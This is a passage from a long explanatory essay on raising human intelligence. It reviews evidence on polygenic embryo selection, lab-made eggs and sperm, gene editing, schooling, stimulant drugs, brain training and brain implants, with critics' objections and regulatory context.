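They then corrected for the test's imperfect reliability. It has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so the same person can do noticeably better or worse on another day. The correlation between two sittings (the test's reliability) is 0.607. This random error makes any real relationship with ability look weaker than it is. The standard correction is to divide by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456.

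The second sample came from ABCD, an American study of child development. It had 736 pairs of siblings or non-identical twins, aged nine or ten, who had taken a set of ten tests. The effect was 0.363 before correction and 0.408 after. The researchers averaged the two samples' corrected results, giving more weight to the more precise one, and got 0.448. With the margin of error, the gain from ten embryos is between about 6.5 and 8.1 points.

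The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's lasting ability, not luck on a short test. But it makes a big difference, since with the uncorrected 0.355, choosing among ten embryos would give 5.8 points. The correction also assumes that the test measures only general ability, apart from random error, when some people may just be good at that sort of puzzle. The researchers checked this by estimating general ability from several tests, which gave a sibling effect of about 0.44 in both samples.

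A bigger problem is that nobody outside the company can rebuild the score. In a note printed with the paper, the journal's editors say that all three reviewers at first asked for the full algorithm. The researchers withheld it because Herasight sells the product. Two reviewers accepted this and one strongly recommended rejection. The editors published the paper with a warning that outsiders cannot independently verify how much variation the score predicts, though they can check other main findings. One of the journal's associate editors consults for the company but, according to the note, had no part in handling the paper. The researchers repeated their analysis with a weaker score made from published data, and the result supports the claim that most of the effect survives among siblings. It can't confirm the 0.448, which Herasight has a commercial reason to want as high as possible.

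A rival company, Nucleus Genomics, predicts almost the same gain. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a technical document of September 2026 in which Nucleus predicts an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The highest-scoring embryo's advantage over an average one is only 7.2 points. Nucleus's model explained about 19 percent of the variation, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44. The agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sell scores and tested them on siblings from UK Biobank.

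Independent evidence on siblings is less favourable. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study of twins from age 7 to 26 that separated differences within families from differences between them. About half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families, according to a summary of the paper, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*. If Herasight's score also lost half its corrected population effect, selecting from ten embryos would add a little over 4 points. However, the twin study did not test Herasight's score, and Herasight's researchers deliberately left out data on years of schooling, which predict poorly within families.

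### Earlier estimates

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the first well-known estimate in 2014, when no useful score for intelligence existed. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that a score could measure all of it. They simulated ten million couples and found that the best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above average. In the formula, their assumption corresponds to an *r* of 0.707, or a score that explains half of all the variation in IQ, far more than any score on sale today explains.

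Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, extended their work in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. He estimated that the common genetic variants used in scores could explain at least 33 percent of the variation in IQ, which would allow a gain of about 9 points from selecting among ten embryos.

Karavani and colleagues estimated how much couples could raise their children's IQ by selecting embryos with the genetic scores available in 2019. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men to make 500 imaginary couples, then simulated ten embryos for each couple by mixing the pair's DNA. The best available score explained only 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ in this group. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gave a gain of about 3 IQ points over the average, or 2.5 with five embryos.

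The same team tested selection on real people by using height, which is much easier to predict than IQ. They had data on 28 families with grown children, averaging nearly ten children each. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families and was shorter than the family average in five. Selection for IQ would involve at least as much luck. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence, a child's IQ could easily be 13 to 19 points above or below the prediction.

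Their forecast has held up well so far. They expected a score explaining four times as much of the variation in IQ to double the gain, to about 6 points from ten embryos. Herasight's score explains 16.4 percent of the variation in the UK Biobank test, nearly four times the 2019 figure, and gives a gain of 5.8 points before the correction for test error.

### The critics and the replies

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, thinks the technology is close to its limit. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev starts from a large study of siblings which found that common variants explain about 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families. No score based on those variants could explain more, however much data went into it. Gusev simulated 100,000 families using a score that reached this limit, and selecting the best of ten embryos raised IQ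 by about 6 points.

That is below Herasight's 7.3, but the two sides are closer than they appear. Before the correction for test error, the Herasight score explains 12.6 percent of the variation (0.355 squared), just under Gusev's ceiling of 14 percent, and it exceeds the ceiling only after the correction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat short, unreliable tests. It would still be surprising if a score had already reached 90 percent of its theoretical maximum, so either the ceiling is somewhat too low or Herasight's figure is somewhat too high.

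| Estimate | Share of IQ variation explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (assumed) | 11.5 points |
| Branwen | 33% (upper bound for common variants) | 9 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 |
| Gusev | 14% (ceiling within families) | 6 |
| Herasight, before correction | 12.6% | 5.8 |
| Herasight, after correction | 20% | 7.3 |
| Nucleus | 19% | 7.2 |

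Gusev also compares the 6 points with how much one person's scores differ when they take an IQ test twice within a month, which is 8 points on average. This is a good reason not to expect visible results in one child. It is a weaker argument about groups, because random test errors cancel out over many people, while a genetic gain would not.

Another of Gusev's objections is harder to answer. Genetic variants that parents carry but do not pass on can still affect a child, for example by influencing how the parents bring the child up. An analysis of UK Biobank found a correlation of −0.588 between these indirect effects and the variants' direct effects on cognitive ability, as if variants that help a child directly tended to do harm through the parents. One would expect them to help in both ways. Gusev doubts that the variants really work like this and takes the result as a sign that the scores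 contain distortions nobody understands yet. Testing on siblings removes much of the problem, since brothers and sisters have the same parents, but it does not explain the negative correlation.

Alexander, who declares conflicts of interest in a footnote, is reassured that Alex Young has worked with Herasight and endorses its research. Both sides cite Young as an expert on how polygenic scores mislead, so his endorsement is some evidence that the research is sound. But he is no longer independent of the company, and its method is still secret.

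Some critics worry more about side effects. Many variants affect several traits, and those that go with higher IQ or more education also go with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease. Alexander replies that parents whose child comes top of the school do not grieve over the slightly higher risk of anorexia, and that selection only picks from the same natural variation. Herasight's researchers looked for such side effects in 20 psychological traits among the ABCD children. Higher scores mostly went with better mental health, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and the researchers found no significant increase in autistic traits. They did not compare siblings for this check, though, so family background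 could explain some of these results.

The scores could also go out of date. University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* points out that researchers estimated the variants' effects in people who grew up with different schools, food and medicine, and that the same variants may have different effects in children born now. The ABCD result is somewhat reassuring, because a score built on British adults worked nearly as well on American children two generations younger. Nobody can yet test the score on children who will grow up in the 2030s.

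### Uptake, price and law

In 2021, Genomic Prediction, an American testing company, announced the first baby chosen by polygenic scores. The company screened for disease and did not offer IQ predictions. By May 2026, according to NPR, the companies in the field said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, resulting in dozens and possibly hundreds of babies. Not all of these parents were selecting for intelligence.

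Screening costs up to $50,000, plus the cost of IVF, which Alexander puts at about $15,000 in the United States. The price of IVF has hardly fallen in 25 years. Disease screening can be much cheaper. In 2025, Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos.

In the United States, companies can sell IQ predictions openly. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* lists intelligence among the traits that Nucleus was still offering to predict in December 2026. In a 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), the founder said the company stays outside the rules for medical devices by not recommending which embryo to implant and by treating trait predictions as separate from medical diagnosis. Live Science (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before anyone uses it to choose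 embryos, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

The pressure on companies has come mainly from bodies without legal power. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinics to offer, and that selection for traits such as intelligence was not part of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, through which the advertising industry regulates itself, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no good evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The finding is consistent with the arithmetic above, since choosing embryos by score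 can raise average IQ by several points and still often miss the embryo that would have the highest IQ.

Even with no legal obstacles, selection would do little to raise a country's average IQ while it depends on IVF, which accounts for only 2 to 3 percent of American births. If all those families had five embryos and got the full 5.5 points, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by about a seventh of a point. Reading a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now, so scoring embryos may well become cheap enough for almost anyone. But IVF would still require hormones and surgery, and most couples who can conceive without them would probably prefer to.

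## Repeated selection, lab-made eggs and gene editing

Extra embryos add less and less to the gain from one round of selection. By the same formula as before, the best of 1,000 embryos would be about 15 IQ points above average and the best of 10,000 about 18. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Heritable polygenic editing*. They think a gain of one standard deviation (15 points) would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. At around $100 to read a genome, scoring 1,000 embryos would cost $100,000.

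To get much further, a laboratory would have to breed the best embryos with one another or rewrite their DNA. Biologists have parts of both methods working, mostly in mice, but nobody has used either to raise a person's intelligence.

### Breeding embryos in the laboratory

Carl Shulman described the breeding method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman later worked it out further with Nick Bostrom. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes their four steps, which amount to this:

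1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and pick the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

A doctor would implant an embryo only after the last round of selection. Normally an embryo has to grow up before it can become a parent, so ten generations take nearly three centuries. At six months a round, a laboratory could complete ten rounds in five years. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds might take a year, but that allows only a month for each, and a man's body needs more than two months to make a sperm cell.

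Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeatedly choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. These limits assume a genetic score that explains half of all the variation in IQ. If the limits scale with the score's accuracy, a score as good as Herasight's would lower them to about 41 and 82 points. Even a gain of 41 points would be extraordinary, since only about one person in 300 now has an IQ of 141 or higher.

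The real gains would be smaller because selection reduces the genetic differences it depends on. Suppose half the copies of some gene in the starting group are the helpful version. The variation this gene contributes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of helpful copies, so it starts at 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when nine-tenths of the copies are helpful, and to zero when all of them are. If every relevant gene had gone from half to nine-tenths helpful copies, the standard deviation among the embryos would be 40 percent lower than at the start, and the next round of selection would gain 40 percent less than the first.

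Breeding also can't supply a variant that none of the original donors had. It can lose helpful variants too, because an embryo inherits DNA in long stretches and a helpful variant may sit among several unhelpful ones. A laboratory that kept only the best embryos in each round would make faster gains at first but permanently lose more of these variants.

Using many donors helps with this and also reduces inbreeding. With only two donors, the second round would already cross siblings, who often carry the same harmful recessive variants (which do damage when a child gets two copies). But a child with dozens of genetic ancestors is barely related to the couple raising it. The laboratory could cross the finished line with the couple's own cells, though *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that this would undo most of the work. Its rough guess for the cost of the first embryos was $1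 million to $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom expected that many families could share such a cost. If they did, their children would be unusually closely related to one another.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Step 2 of the loop doesn't exist yet for humans, but it exists, or nearly exists, in mice. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into usable eggs, as Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts. The eggs produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups themselves. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), a long survey of possible methods, explains that the mouse methods rely on tissue from the ovaries or testes of other mice, and that laboratories could not get the equivalent human tissue in large amounts.

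Conception, a company that works with Hayashi, is trying to make the supporting tissue as well. Its researchers turn blood cells into stem cells, then turn some of those into future egg cells and others into the helper cells that surround eggs in an ovary. Together the cells form tiny artificial ovaries. In June 2026 the company announced that these contained early human eggs, called primary oocytes. The cells had begun meiosis, the division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two. In March 2025, Benson-Tilsen had written that nobody had achieved this in female human cells made from stem cells. It looks like real progress, although the evidence is the company's own account. Conception still has to grow the eggs to maturity, and it has not reported fertilising any.

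Work on sperm has reached a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania mixed cells made from human and macaque stem cells with supporting cells from the testes of developing mice, then transplanted the mixture into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that some of the cells began meiosis but none matured fully. Some people are already trying to commercialise the idea. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) examined claims about lab-made human sperm in November and found that scientific and safety problems remain.

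Another route to eggs borrows the technique behind Dolly the cloned sheep. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes preliminary work in which scientists used it to make fertilisable human eggs from skin cells. The technique might one day help an infertile woman to have a genetically related child. It is much less useful for selection, because it puts the DNA of a body cell into an existing egg, so a laboratory that wanted a thousand new eggs would need at least a thousand donated ones.

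### The problem of chemical marks

Even a mature egg with perfect DNA might not produce a healthy child. DNA carries chemical marks that help turn genes on and off. Eggs and sperm have different patterns of marks, and a fetus needs both. Nobody knows exactly which of these marks matter, or how to put a full set on human DNA in a laboratory. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck for the field, ahead of the need for better scores or editing.

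Cloning gives some idea of what happens when the marks are wrong. Dolly's makers started with 277 eggs carrying the DNA of adult cells. Twenty-nine grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one lamb was born. Many clones born alive are unhealthy. In one set of results on cattle, 42 percent of cloned calves died between delivery and 150 days of age. In 2006, a team fertilised mouse eggs with sperm-like cells grown from stem cells. The pups that survived to birth were too large or too small, had abnormal marks, and died within five months.

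So a partial solution could be worse than none, because a method that nearly works may produce a sick child, while one that fails completely produces no pregnancy. Iterated selection is especially vulnerable because every round shuffles together DNA carrying the mother's marks and DNA carrying the father's. The laboratory would have to erase and reset the marks before the last embryo could develop normally.

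Growing cells for months also lets mutations build up, and some mutations that help cells thrive in a dish also help tumours grow. Regularly sequencing the cells' DNA should catch most of these, though it costs money and means discarding some cells.

### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule that matches a chosen stretch of DNA and brings an enzyme to it. The original version cuts the DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut badly. A newer version, base editing, changes a single letter with less damage. Researchers at Columbia University have used it on human embryos that they never intended for pregnancy (Gefen, 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). They edited the embryos at the single-cell stage (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos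 Could "Open the Floodgates"*). An edit at that stage could reach every cell in the body.

One edit can prevent a disease caused by one faulty gene, but it would barely raise intelligence. Benson-Tilsen estimates that nearly every variant linked to IQ changes it by less than half a point. A gain of 30 points would therefore probably take several hundred edits, and more than 60 even if they all targeted the strongest variants.

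A laboratory would most likely make the changes in stem cells. It would make perhaps 20 edits, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, pick a cell with the right changes and no damage, and repeat the process with that cell. If each round took two weeks, 300 edits would take about 30 weeks. Someone would then have to turn the edited cell into an embryo, which raises the problem of the marks again.

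Visscher and colleagues calculated how gene editing could affect disease, using variants from large genetic studies. They assumed that the variants cause the differences in risk and that editing works perfectly. Under these assumptions, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to below 0.6 percent. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

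Those effects are so large because a few rare variants protect strongly and nearly everyone lacks them. Depression is probably a better guide to intelligence, since it depends more on many small effects, and there ten edits only reduced the risk from 15 percent to 9. In the standard model, in which people become ill when their total risk passes a threshold, this is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The same shift in IQ would be 4 or 5 points, which fits Benson-Tilsen's estimate of under half a point per edit. (Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, though they say editing might one day change it a great deal.)

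Their assumption about causes matters more for editing than for selection. Many variants in a score are only markers, inherited along with the variants that affect the trait. Selection can use these markers because choosing an embryo means choosing the whole stretch of DNA, but editing only the marker has no useful effect. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the true cause is often one of about five neighbouring variants. Someone who picked at random would be right a fifth of the time, so 300 edits would have the effect of 60 correct ones.

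In Visscher and colleagues' model of heart disease, being wrong about the two strongest of ten variants shrank the reduction in risk from 32-fold to between nine- and tenfold. Larger studies should gradually identify more of the true causes. Markers could also cause problems for iterated selection, because each round of breeding separates some of them from the variants they stand for, which slowly makes the score less accurate.

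Editors can also change the wrong piece of DNA. If each of 300 edits had a 1 percent chance of doing damage somewhere else, only about one cell in 20 would escape damage. This is tolerable in a dish of stem cells, where a technician can read the DNA and throw away the damaged cells, but it would be disastrous in an embryo, where there are no spare cells to choose from.

### Benson-Tilsen's case and the objections to it

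Benson-Tilsen thinks several strong methods could plausibly become feasible within two decades, for "much less than a Manhattan project". The survey's main argument is that there are many routes and they can help one another. If one fails, others could still work, and a partial success in one might supply what another lacks. For instance, editing could repair mutations that build up during selection, and lab-made eggs would be useful for nearly every method.

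In chromosome selection, a laboratory would collect the best chromosomes from several cells and put them together in one. An ordinary embryo has a mixture of good and bad chromosomes whose effects largely cancel out, and choosing each chromosome separately avoids this. Benson-Tilsen calculates that the method could produce a score more than six standard deviations above average from one couple's DNA. If the score correlates with IQ at 0.4, that is about 36 IQ points in a single round. The method might also avoid the problem of the marks if the chromosomes came from natural sperm or embryos and kept their existing marks.

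Nobody knows how to select individual chromosomes. They are too small to pick up with existing instruments, machines that sort them would probably break the DNA, and the DNA in sperm is packed too tightly to get at. Benson-Tilsen, who says "I'm not a biologist", lists these problems and warns against "layman's optimism". The calculations of how strong selection could be are probably sound given their assumptions. The time estimates deserve less trust, because they depend on laboratory work that could stall for decades at any step.

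Visscher and colleagues, who include leading geneticists, forecast slightly slower progress. They think editing tens or hundreds of disease variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, and they call the present barriers "formidable". In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment in the same issue of *Nature*, other scientists object even to this, arguing that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Part of the worry is that most variants affect more than one trait, so a variant that protects against one disease may promote another. Nobody can predict what an unprecedented combination will do to a developing fetus.

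This is a strong objection to trying the methods soon, but a weaker argument that they can never work, since ordinary reproduction also creates new combinations of variants in every child. However, the combinations that gene editors have in mind would be much more extreme.

### Predicting people who have never existed

Polygenic scores are based on data from living people. Among several hundred thousand volunteers, the highest score is probably a little under five standard deviations above average. Using Herasight's figure for predictive accuracy, each standard deviation of score corresponds to 6.7 IQ points, so five correspond to about 34. Forecasts of larger gains extend a straight line past the last data point. Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for ten rounds of selection would mean an IQ of 230, where the scale no longer has a clear meaning.

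The line might hold for some way. Chicken breeders have produced birds that weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of the 1950s, far outside the original range. Visscher and colleagues also note that in selection experiments on animals, the effects of most variants add up. But the heavier chickens are prone to leg and heart trouble. Their breeders also had the advantage of weighing real birds in every generation and breeding from the ones that did well, while a laboratory using iterated embryo selection would have only the score to go on.

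If the score contained a mistake, such as credit for a variant that is merely common in well-off families, every round of selection would compound it. One round would do little harm, but ten could leave the embryos with many variants that raise the score and do nothing for the child. The negative correlation that Gusev pointed out suggests that current scores are distorted in some way, and nobody knows how they would perform under repeated selection.

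The body may also limit how far a trait can safely be changed. Benson-Tilsen expects that pushing IQ too high would cause severe physiological problems, and that several of the methods in the survey could reach the point where further change is unsafe. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive. Even enthusiasts treat the size of the possible effect as an open question. *Some reprogenetics related projects you could help with*, a list of research its writer would like to see, includes the question "Can genomic vectoring have large effects?" Genomic vectoring means steering a genome towards a high score by any method.

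### Laws, attitudes and the wait for results

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV, and he was later imprisoned. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit creating genetically modified children, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, a critical response to Visscher and colleagues.

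Public opinion varies more than the law. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 percent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. In another survey, of 6,800 Americans, about 40 percent considered heritable editing morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and only 17 percent thought it wrong. Visscher and colleagues suggest that if some countries allowed such editing, others might feel pressure to follow. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about embryo selection, noting that public approval of IVF was low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and then rose sharply.

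Changing the law would not produce results any sooner. Breeding ten generations of embryos in five years would amount to only one trial, because the first useful measure of intelligence is still a school-age test. Experiments on mice and monkeys could show whether lab-made eggs produce healthy animals, but not whether a particular set of 300 variants makes a person better at mathematics. Doctors would see some problems at birth, but would need about twenty years to assess fertility and adult mental health.

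Researchers could try several versions on different children at the same time. They would learn more from each trial, but it would take just as long and put more children at risk. Parents or a government could also trust the score and go straight to a large change. A more careful team might try for 10 points, then 20, then 40, waiting each time until the children were ten years old, so the three trials would take more than thirty years.

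## Raising the abilities of living adults

Enhancing living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, since an adult who takes a pill in the morning can take a test that afternoon. Such quick results have let researchers run many trials. Most of the gains they have found are small, and few make the next gain easier.

### Schooling

The best-supported way to raise someone's intelligence is to keep them in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 results from more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with everyone else exaggerates the effect of schooling. Researchers have avoided this problem in three ways, with rather different results.

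| Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a law made everyone stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The 5.2 figure is the least relevant to adults, because the children were about ten when they took the tests, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

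Changes in the law give better evidence, because pupils don't choose when they happen. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. When the men affected took the army's intelligence test at 19, each extra year of school had raised their scores by about 3.7 points.

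For people who have already left school, the effect of university is more relevant. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, reanalysed data on Britons born in 1970, who took an intelligence test at age 10 and a numeracy test at 34. A test at age 10 is an imperfect measure of intelligence at 18, so adjusting for it removes only part of the future students' head start, and the rest looks like an effect of university. After correcting for this and for the coarse scoring of the adult test, they estimated a gain of 0.4 points a year, or less than two points for a four-year degree. This is one dataset, and numeracy is only part of intelligence, but they point out that no earlier study of higher education had corrected for the problem.

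It's also unclear whether the extra points reflect a gain in general ability or only in particular skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell, because most studies used separate tests of memory, reasoning and so on. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd, Kievit and Lerch (2025) studied a 1972 British law that kept pupils in school until 16. Brain scans taken decades later showed no difference between people born just before and just after the cutoff. The gain could still be real but too small for a scanner to detect. Only about 10 percent of the people in this sample would have left at 15 without the law, which also makes any effect harder to see.

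Schooling compounds to some extent, since a child who can read can learn many other things from books. But Eriksson and colleagues found that the first two years of higher education had a somewhat larger effect than the later ones, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains keep adding up. Most people in rich countries have also had more than a decade of school, so they already have much of the benefit it can give.

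### Stimulants and modafinil

Students and office workers often take prescription drugs to try to think better. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a drug or a placebo and then did mental tests. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved results by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and by a little over 0.4 each for recall and sustained attention, where it helped most. The overall improvement would be about 3 points on an IQ scale, though the tests measured narrower skills. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, improved results by 0.12 standard deviations, and d-amphetamine had no detectable effect.

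Simple laboratory tests may overstate the drugs' benefits. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder puzzle, in which people try to pack the most valuable load a knapsack can carry from items of different weights and values. Forty adults each did the task on four days, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as people on the placebo spent on the hardest ones. But on all three drugs, each move added less value, and the finished knapsacks were worth slightly less. Participants who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on a drug, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people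 try harder but less systematically. The doses were at the high end of normal practice, so smaller ones might do less harm.

Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*. They compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The differences were in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, and closely resembled the effect of a longer night's sleep. They found no significant difference in the brain's attention networks, and a trial with five adults showed a similar pattern. If the researchers are right, the drugs help tired or bored people use the ability they have, and do little for someone already alert and motivated.

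Methylphenidate also gave a disappointing result in a mock exam. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and answer questions on them a day later. Some took the drug before studying, some before the exam, and some not at all. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, respectively, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But with about 25 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group.

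None of this compounds. The drug wears off within a day, and the next dose starts from the same brain.

### Brain training and electrical stimulation

Cognitive training has some effect that lasts after it ends. Most programs exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one common exercise, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, three steps earlier. The program gets harder as the person improves. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, distinguish "near transfer", an improvement on similar tasks, from "far transfer", an improvement in something different, such as reasoning. Only far transfer would make a person more intelligent in general.

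The benefit of training shrinks quickly as tasks become less like the one practised. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies, which found a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained task or close copies of it, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on tests of abilities related to intelligence. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala conclude from more recent meta-analyses that training produces no overall gain on tasks very different from those practised, with little real variation between types of training.

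Earlier reviews were more hopeful, partly because many studies compared trainees with people who did nothing. Trainees who expect to improve may try harder on the final test. Rodas and colleagues explain that researchers can account for this by giving the control group a dummy program of the same length, and that the benefit in the 87-study analysis was smaller against such groups. Some results are better. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults who practised several mental skills got better at remembering to carry out errands in a simulated week. That could be very useful to them, but it is a much smaller gain than better scientific reasoning would be.

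Weak transfer also prevents gains from compounding. If practice with letters doesn't help someone learn chemistry, it won't help them work out a better way to train their brain either.

Electrical stimulation is meant to change the brain more directly, by passing a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. In 2015, Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter reviewed studies of single sessions of direct current in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they could analyse. Critics replied that pooling studies with different electrode positions could hide real effects. Alternating current, intended to strengthen the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. In 2023, Shrey Grover and colleagues pooled about a hundred studies and reported modest to moderate improvements in mental performance. These were mostly gains on particular laboratory tasks, so it is again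 unclear whether they carry over to dissimilar tasks. There is also no good evidence that one course of stimulation makes the next work better.

### Brain implants

Implants have had much more dramatic effects, but in people who had lost an ability. Cochlear implants let many deaf people hear speech, and electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In trials, paralysed people have used implants to move a cursor, control a robotic arm and speak through a computer. For speech, electrodes record activity in the neurons that would normally move the mouth. A program learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds, then turns the person's attempts to speak into words. In results published in 2024, one man with motor neurone disease could communicate with very few errors at about 30 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

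The implant replaces a broken connection between the man's brain and muscles, and he could already form sentences in his head. It would give a healthy person a slower way to speak than using their mouth.

A faster connection might not help much either. Matt Angle works at Paradromics, a company that makes implants, and so has reason to promote them. Yet in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts for the sake of argument an estimate that people think and act at only 10 to 50 bits per second, and concludes that a 1959 telephone modem could carry everything a person wants to do. On that view, thinking is the bottleneck. Angle still wants faster implants, but the argument for them is about richer experience rather than higher intelligence. A blind person who wants to see a child's face, for example, will not be satisfied with a spoken description.

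An experimental memory implant comes closest to real enhancement. Researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, while the patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on the patients' own successful attempts, and in 2018 they reported that recall had improved by about a third. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so it isn't clear that a healthy brain would gain as much.

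Improvements to implants can compound in one respect, since engineers can improve the decoding program without another operation, though new electrodes require surgery. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models a person whose attached computer keeps improving. In the model, the computer's power can grow without limit, but the brain can exchange only so much information with it, which limits how far the person can take part in decisions. Kitamura concludes that implants alone will not keep people level with AI, and suggests adding brain tissue grown from stem cells. The model contains no data and assumes that such tissue could grow in size and usefulness indefinitely, but the argument about limited information exchange doesn't depend on that assumption.

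### Editing genes in an adult brain

Some people hope to improve adults' existing brain tissue. In a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, two writers using the names GeneSmith and kman proposed making many small genetic edits throughout an adult's brain, targeting the kinds of variants that embryo editors would.

The main practical problem is getting the editing molecules into the brain. In 2025, doctors treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by sending a custom base editor to his liver inside tiny fatty particles. The liver takes up such particles readily, but a barrier of tightly joined cells keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. Surgeons can inject a harmless virus carrying a new gene straight into the brain, and American regulators approved such a treatment in 2024 for a rare inherited disorder. That treatment needs to reach only one small region, though, while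 intelligence depends on networks spread across much of the brain.

Viruses have other drawbacks. The type most used in gene therapy is too small to hold a standard base editor, so researchers usually split the editor between two viruses, and a cell has to receive both halves. The immune system also learns to recognise the virus, and a second dose may fail or cause a dangerous reaction, so the first round of improvement could make the next one harder.

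Adult neurons don't divide, so a technician can't grow a new brain from the best-edited cell, as a laboratory could with stem cells. Many of the variants may also take effect while the brain is developing, in which case changing them at 40 would be too late.

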